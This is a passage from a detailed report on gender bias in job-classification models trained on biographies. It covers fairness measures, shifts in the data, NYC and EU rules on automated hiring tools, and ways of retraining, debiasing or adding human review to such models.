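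Now take a woman whose biography gave her a 60% chance of being a nurse under the old mix, or odds of 1.5. Under the new mix, her odds are 1.5 × 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.6, a chance of 37.5%. "Physician" is now the better guess, but the classifier still labels her "nurse". Someone who cares only about accuracy should therefore object to this error too.

On a second view, unequal errors are objectionable even when they reduce the total number of errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues relate their TPR gap to equality of opportunity, a criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. It requires that people who hold a job have the same chance of being recognised, whatever their group. By this standard, the directory's classifier is unfair from the start, because it recognises 98% of male physicians but only 90% of female ones.

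Critics can reply that equal treatment can still be bad treatment. If the classifier mislabelled 10% of male physicians instead of 2%, the gap would disappear, but 48 more men would have the wrong label and no woman would be better off. The gap should therefore not be the only target, but the position still holds, because an auditor can require error rates that are both equal and low.

If women physicians more often work in fields whose descriptions resemble nursing, a classifier could recognise a smaller share of them than of male physicians even if it made no use of gender. Under equality of opportunity, that would be unfair. Someone who objects only to discrimination by the classifier would first check whether swapping the pronouns changes the labels. For a recruiter's search, equality of opportunity seems the better standard, because the women lose the same chance of a job whatever the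 cause. The cause matters more when the operator decides what to repair.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also draw on the idea of compounding injustice from political philosophy. It holds that people have a duty not to harm victims of injustice through actions that are informed by that injustice and would compound it. If discrimination kept women out of medicine, it also reduced the number of women physicians in the training data. The classifier then uses that shortage as evidence that women who did become physicians are not physicians.

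This view explains why the composition shift may matter more than one would expect from its error rate. 300 more women in the directory have become physicians, and the recruiter's search misses 30 of them, partly because so few women were physicians before.

De-Arteaga and colleagues limit this view to imbalances that result from past discrimination. Establishing that cause is much harder than measuring an error rate. The limit could also lead an auditor to treat men in nursing differently from women in surgery, although the classifier disadvantages both minorities in the same way.

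The statistical version of the idea has another weakness. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a classifier compounds an imbalance when the gender with the lower TPR is also the minority. After the composition shift, women make up 62.5% of physicians but only 60.5% of those the classifier finds. Its errors therefore bring the balance slightly closer to even, although the search misses more women than before. Anyone who holds this view has to appeal to the injustice itself, because women are no longer the minority.

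For searches and recommenders, equality of opportunity is the most practical guide of the three, because it concerns each person's chance and an auditor can measure it without resolving questions about the past. For statistics, accurate totals are a reasonable main aim, as long as the agency checks them separately for women and men. The idea of compounding injustice is most useful for deciding which errors to fix first.

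### Differences among women

Equal error rates for women and men can hide unequal treatment within each group. Cheng and colleagues studied this in Bias in Bios by asking whether a classifier treats women differently depending on how closely their biographies match gender norms. They call such a pattern social norm bias and measure it in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict, from a biography without names or pronouns, whether the person uses "she". Its probability serves as a score for how feminine the text is by the dataset's own norms.
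2. Among the women in one job, calculate the rank correlation between that score and the classifier's probability for their true job. A negative result means that the classifier is less confident about women whose biographies read as more feminine.
3. Repeat this for all 28 jobs and compare the results with the share of women in each job.

If the correlations rise with the share of women, feminine writing helps women less, or harms them more, in male-dominated jobs. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern even in classifiers already adjusted to reduce the gap between women and men. Some methods that change the training reduced the pattern, but methods that adjust the outputs after training did not reduce it at all.

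Suppose a classifier gives two women surgeons probabilities of 45% and 30% for "surgeon", and the woman with the lower score has a biography that reads as more feminine. A developer adds 10 percentage points to every woman's score to close the gap with men. With a cut-off of 50%, the classifier now labels the first woman a surgeon but still misses the second. More women pass, but a rank correlation doesn't change because it depends only on their order, which is the same.

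Cheng and colleagues assume that a fair classifier would show no link with gender norms. This is open to dispute because words such as "midwife" indicate both gender and work, so the researchers also tested a version of the score limited to norms that are irrelevant to the occupation. Different scoring models can also give different results, so they present the method as a way to look for remaining harm, not as a definitive measure.

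For the staff directory, a stable TPR gap therefore does not show that all women face the same risk of being mislabelled. A template that asks physicians to write about patients and families could cause the classifier to label some women physicians as nurses without affecting others. An auditor can check for this by comparing the error rates of women physicians with high and low scores.

### How far to trust a fairness score

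Fairness scores can be unreliable. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, drew 50 samples from Bias in Bios at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies. Every sample kept the dataset's share of women and men in each job. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest. This gave 200 models that differed mainly in the biographies they were trained on.

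In the smaller samples, most models recognised women surgeons less often than men, but some showed the opposite bias. This can happen because a sample of 10,000 contains only 51 women surgeons, of whom about 15 end up in the test data, so classifying one woman differently changes their TPR by almost 7 points. When Jourdan and colleagues compared the stability of the scores across jobs, they had to leave out 15 of the 28 jobs because at least one sample had no predictions for one gender.

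Part of this instability comes from training a new model each time. An auditor of a fixed classifier faces only the variation in the test data, but that variation is still large with 15 people.

Jourdan and colleagues found that demographic parity was the most stable measure and recommend it for small datasets. It is stable because it uses every label the classifier gives, right or wrong, but for the same reason it moved in the wrong direction in the staff directory. An auditor who wants to know about false nurse labels would do better to report the number of errors, even with a wide margin of uncertainty.

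The same change can also improve one fairness measure and worsen another. Jourdan and colleagues replaced all first names with "Camille" and made all pronouns and titles the same gender. The models then labelled more women as surgeons and as physicians. The TPR and parity gaps moved in women's favour, but the precision gap moved in men's favour, because precision tends to fall when a model assigns a label more often. An organisation could therefore report either an improvement or a deterioration, depending on which score it chose.

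Even with 120,000 biographies, the models correctly labelled women physicians more often than men physicians. This gap is the reverse of the one in the invented directory, and it fits poorly with the story of the woman physician labelled "nurse". But with 28 jobs to choose from, a TPR gap does not show which wrong labels physicians receive. For instance, the models might mistake male physicians for surgeons more often, while most of the physicians they mistake for nurses are women. An audit for this kind of drift should count how many women and men physicians are labelled "nurse".

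### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law in the United States to regulate automated hiring tools, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). As passed, it prohibits employers from using such a tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Because the law requires an audit only once a year, a change in the inputs could affect people for months before an auditor looked.

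The city's 2023 rules base the audit on selection rates, which makes it a test of demographic parity. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For the label "physician" in the staff directory, the ratio for women rises from 0.52 to 0.72 after the composition shift. The audit would show a clear improvement even though the classifier missed more women physicians.

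The rules also define a candidate as someone who has applied for a particular position. The law would therefore seem not to cover a recruiter who uses a classifier to search web biographies for people to contact.

Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has more money and staff and a new data analysis unit. The alert advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools before the department contacts them.

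The European Union's AI Act goes further on monitoring, but the relevant duties do not apply yet. The Act classes systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, which would probably cover the recruiter's search, and perhaps the job site, but not the statistics agency's coder. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the rules for these systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The Parliament attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

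Once the rules apply, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* will require companies that provide high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. Providers must monitor whether their systems still comply with the Act, but the article does not name a fairness measure or a tolerance. If a provider chose demographic parity, the harmless shift in the directory would trigger the strongest warning.

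The organisation that uses the system also has duties under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026. It must monitor the system and, where it controls the inputs, make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that introduced a new biography template would therefore have reason to test it first. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

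The employer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a new template, but not a change in a profession's gender mix, which takes years. An employer that deleted its logs after six months would have no earlier labels to compare with the new ones.

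## Does retraining or debiasing fix the problem?

Retraining or debiasing can reduce false nurse labels if it addresses the change that caused them, but a repair for the wrong cause can add more. Even a well-chosen update needs separate checks for each gender, because a model can improve overall while the gap between women and men grows.

### Matching the repair to the cause

If only the share of nurses has changed, the operator can correct the prior, the part of the calculation that reflects how common each job is. The words in a biography are as good a clue as before, so Bayes' rule changes only one factor:

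new odds of "nurse" = old odds × (new ratio of nurses to physicians / old ratio)

When the staff directory goes from 200 nurses to 400 and the number of physicians stays at 800, the ratio of nurses to physicians rises from 0.25 to 0.5, which doubles each person's odds of being a nurse. A biography that had a 40% chance of belonging to a nurse now has a 57% chance. Adjusting the classifier's probabilities in this way needs no retraining, and it lowers the expected number of errors if those probabilities were accurate before the change. The adjusted classifier recognises more nurses but also mislabels some more physicians as nurses.

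The same correction makes the errors worse after a wording shift. With the new template, the usual estimate puts nurses at 27.2% of the directory, although the true share is still 20%. Correcting the prior to match would multiply everyone's odds of "nurse" by about 1.5. The classifier would then give that label to anyone whose original probability of being a nurse was above 40%, instead of 50%, which would add to the false labels that inflated the estimate. The right fix is to collect texts written with the new template, have people label them, and retrain.

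For a composition shift, the aim is to make the classifier rely less on gender, so that its errors depend less on how many physicians are women. Invariant risk minimisation and switching off gender features are two ways to do this. An operator who records gender could also correct the prior separately for each group, as Asiaee and Aryan do. In the directory, that would multiply women's odds of "nurse" by 0.4 and men's by 2. The labels would then depend explicitly on gender, and the operator would have to redo the correction whenever the mix changed.

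The table shows the result of applying these repairs to Helen Marsh's biography, using the earlier sum, where a total above zero means "nurse". We assume that physicians now use the phrase about patient care as often as nurses do, so a retrained classifier gives it no weight.

| Repair | Prior | "She" | Patient-care phrase | Other words | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.77 | +0.61 | +0.69 | −0.22 | +0.31 | Nurse |
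| Prior corrected with the wrong estimate | −0.37 | +0.61 | +0.69 | −0.22 | +0.71 | Nurse |
| Retraining on new texts | −0.77 | +0.61 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.38 | Physician |
| No weight on gender | −0.77 | 0 | +0.69 | −0.22 | −0.30 | Physician |

Removing the weight on "she" happens to correct Marsh's label too. Physicians whose biographies resemble nurses' more closely would still get the wrong one.

### Unlabelled data can point to the wrong repair

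Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove that choosing a repair from unlabelled inputs alone, such as the new biographies, can fail however good the selection rule is. In their simplest example, a classifier gives each person a score and labels everyone above zero "positive". If the average score rises because everyone's score has gone up by the same amount, the cut-off should go up too. If it rises because there are more positive people, the cut-off should go down. With "nurse" as the positive label, a new template could cause the first kind of rise and a hiring round the second, yet the average would look the same.

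Knowing more about the inputs does not always help in deciding whether to adapt a model. Jhawar and Wang construct two situations in which the unlabelled data have the same distribution. Adapting the model cuts its error rate from 56% to 25% in one and raises it from 21% to 53% in the other. If both situations are equally likely, any rule that uses only the inputs will be wrong at least half the time.

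*MASH-Bench* (2026) tests models that classify the risk of mass shootings on real data from several sources. On one source, the models found none of the highest-risk cases. Correcting the prior using the true share of each risk level recovered none of them in any of five runs.

### What new labels cost

Retraining after a wording shift requires people to code new texts. According to Langezaal and colleagues, a trained occupation coder codes about 2,700 job descriptions a month. At that rate, one person would need a little over half a month to code the 1,600 biographies needed to detect a rise in errors from 10% to 13%. Choosing between two jobs is easier than choosing among hundreds of codes, but a biography takes longer to read than the two to four words that coders often receive.

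The resulting labels also contain errors. Langezaal and colleagues cite agreement rates between coders of 42% to 71%, and the same coder may give one description different codes on different days. Cheaper labour may not help. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025), workers earned three cents for each judgement of whether a predicted occupation was accurate, and their agreement was only 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.52 when the answer was obvious, and that figure is probably a better guide to how well such workers would tell nurses from physicians.

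Langezaal and colleagues report that automatically accepting every code the software assigns with a confidence above 95% would reduce manual coding by 20% to 56%. That would be risky when retraining a biased classifier, because any woman physician it confidently labels "nurse" would enter the new training data as a nurse. In another test, showing coders the predictions only as suggestions reduced their work by 37.5% without making the results less valid.

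### Ten years of updates in veterans' hospitals

No published study seems to follow an occupation classifier through years of updates, but *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) does this for clinical risk models, using 1.74 million surgical cases from US veterans' hospitals. The models used patients' records, not free text, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The researchers trained them on cases from 2013 and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, both with and without updates.

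A monitor compared predicted risks with actual outcomes for all patients together and triggered an update when the match got worse. This happened twice for the mortality model, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. Each update recalibrated the model's probabilities instead of retraining it from scratch. The simplest kind of recalibration adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, as the prior correction does.

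Without updates, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. Updating returned the gap to about its original size for readmission and partly reduced it for mortality, but did not change it for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost more accuracy for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the new gap.

On another measure, updating the pneumonia model left a larger gap between men and women in later years than not updating it. Without updates, the model's predicted risks became less reliable for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap. Because that narrowing came from worse predictions for men, the larger gap after updating does not mean the updates were a mistake. Davis and colleagues think the updates probably helped men more than women because men made up 91% of the cases, so an update fitted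 to everyone mostly fitted men.

Recalibrating an occupation classifier for everyone at once could have similar side effects. If an operator lowered everyone's odds of "nurse" to offset the new template, some women physicians would again be labelled correctly, but the classifier would miss even more male nurses, whom it already misses more often than female nurses.

### Retraining on generated biographies

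An operator who lacks labelled texts might ask a language model to write some. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* tests what happens when a model trains on its own writing. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, on 27,752 real biographies, with equal numbers from 28 jobs. In each of five further rounds, the model wrote a new set of biographies and trained on it. It either continued the opening of a real biography ("seeded" generation) or wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples ("few-shot" generation). For comparison, the researchers trained a copy repeatedly on the real biographies.

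After each round, the model chose between two possible jobs for each person in a separate set of real biographies. In the table, "gap" combines the TPR gender gaps of all 28 jobs, in percentage points. "Knowledge" is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test.

| Further rounds | Real: gap | Real: knowledge | Seeded: gap | Seeded: knowledge | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: knowledge |
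|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 38.2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 36.3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | – | – | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

With seeded generation, the gap rose from 13.2 to 20.4 points by the fourth round. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 16.1 to 11.5 over the same rounds. This improvement is not very reassuring, because perplexity was measured on each round's training text, and a model predicts its own writing easily.

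With few-shot generation, the gap peaked at 18.8 points and then fell to 13.5, but accuracy fell from 80.1% to 71.7% over the five rounds.

The paper argues that bias grows before a model's general abilities decline. The first seeded round fits this, since the gap grew by 2.7 points while the knowledge score barely moved. But the score had clearly fallen by the second round with both kinds of generated text. It also fell steadily with real biographies, where the gap did not grow. So the generated text seems to widen the gap, while much of the lost knowledge comes from repeated training on any biographies, real or generated.

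The overall gap can also be small when the gap among nurses is large. After five few-shot rounds, the overall gap was almost back to its starting level, but the model recognised male nurses 28.7 points less often than female nurses, compared with 8.8 points at the start. The test always pairs physicians with nurses, so the model labels every physician it misses as a nurse. After the fourth seeded round, it made this error 43.7 points more often for women physicians than for men. The difference was 5.1 points one round earlier and 11.8 points one round later, so the peak may be partly chance.

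Starting each round from an earlier version of the model preserved more of its knowledge, but the gap still reached 17.9 points with seeded generation and 18.9 with few-shot. Larger models may behave differently.

### Debiasing methods compared

*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* compares eight debiasing methods on Bias in Bios. They work in three ways:

- **Balancing the training data.** Downsampling discards biographies until each job has equal numbers of women and men. Reweighting keeps them all but makes each male nurse count about ten times as much as each female nurse.
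- **Hiding gender inside the model.** In adversarial training, a second network tries to guess gender from the classifier's internal numbers, and the classifier learns to make this harder. A variant uses several such networks. Null-space projection finds the direction w that best predicts gender and removes it from the internal numbers h, giving h − (w · h / w · w) w. It then repeats the process with whatever gender information remains.
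- **Equalising errors.** Two methods add a penalty when the training error differs between groups. A third, FairBatch, picks more training examples from groups that the classifier handles badly.

The naive Bayes formula shows why balancing should help. If half of the nurses and half of the physicians are women, "she" is equally common in both jobs, and its contribution falls from +0.61 to zero. Balancing reduces accuracy somewhat while the old gender mix lasts, because gender still helps to predict the job.

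The researchers varied the gender mix of the training data and kept the test data the same. Women made up 90% of the nurses in the first training set, then 50%, then 10%, with matching changes in other jobs. For a deployed classifier, the training data stay fixed and the inputs change, but in both cases the gender mix of the inputs differs from that of the training data.

All the methods except null-space projection kept the gender gap fairly stable as the mix changed, and the two adversarial methods did best. Accuracy was similar for every method except downsampling, which throws away too much data. Based on the study's counts, balancing every job while keeping the jobs' relative sizes would leave only about 14% of the biographies.

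The ranking changed when the researchers also varied how common each job was. One of the penalty methods did best when both jobs and genders were unbalanced, because it corrects both imbalances. FairBatch stopped working when some groups had almost no members. The paper concludes that no method is best for all data, so an operator would need to test several. Testing requires a sample with known jobs and genders, and the researchers also used such a sample to choose each method's settings.

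Newer results do not change that conclusion. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 to name people's jobs from their biographies and measured the overall TPR gap between women and men. The gap was 6.1 points without debiasing and 7.3 points with a debiasing prefix in the prompt. Self-debiasing reduced the gap to 5.5 points and raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.5%. The paper reports a much stronger effect for one of its own methods, which does not change the prompt. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to a model's internal numbers, reports competitive accuracy on biographies and leading results on demographic parity, but demographic parity is a poor measure of false nurse labels.

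A smaller gap may also mean that both groups are worse off. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) describes this as the usual pattern in earlier studies of language and image models. In its own tests on tabular data, eight methods raised the disadvantaged group's rates and lowered the other group's. An operator should therefore check the error rates for women and men separately. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) also recommends separating the effect of correcting for the new population from the effect of the fairness method. Otherwise debiasing may get credit for an improvement that the correction alone would have achieved.

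### Separate cut-offs for women and men

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still change how it turns probabilities into labels. Narla tested a widely used tool that sets a different cut-off for each group. The tool narrowed the gap in demographic parity in 9 of 14 cases where the gap started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it started below 0.05.

The five failures among the large gaps came from how Narla measured or fitted the cut-offs. Four disappeared when groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data were left out, and the fifth disappeared when the cut-offs were chosen on data the model had not trained on. The evidence that the tool harms nearly fair models is weaker, because it comes from only four cases in two lending datasets.

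Even a successful correction can do damage. One model flagged borrowers with low incomes as likely to default 2.8 times as often as those with high incomes. The correction brought the ratio to almost 1, but the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%, although only 20% defaulted. Part of this increase came from a change in what the cut-offs were chosen to maximise, and Narla did not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the fairness rule.

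None of these datasets contained biographies. For the staff directory, equal error rates would be a better target than parity. The operator could require a higher probability before labelling a woman "nurse". This would mislabel fewer women physicians as nurses, but the classifier would also miss more women who are nurses.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

The remaining option is to have people check the labels the classifier is least sure about. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated this for an environmental classifier that was 92.7% accurate on its own. Accuracy rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time, but fell to 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time. Review slightly raised total costs when a missed case cost little, but cut them by 78% when a miss cost 20 times as much. The expense might be easier to justify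 for labels used in a recruiter's search than for labels used in a table of statistics.

Low confidence is also an imperfect guide to which labels need checking. If reviewers see only low-confidence labels, they will miss a woman physician whom the classifier confidently labels "nurse". *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertain predictions are often concentrated in under-represented groups, and that withholding them can widen the accuracy gap between groups in the remaining cases. The reviewed cases are also a skewed sample for retraining. In tests that included hate-speech detection, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that systems that send uncertain cases to reviewers sent a disproportionate number from the less common class.

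An operator can choose cases for review by a fixed rule instead of by the classifier's confidence. BLS did this when its staff hand-coded every report that mentioned COVID-19. In the staff directory, reviewers could check every "nurse" label. After the wording shift, accurate reviewers would find all 96 false labels in 283 checks. In a directory 100 times as large, these checks would take one coder more than ten months.
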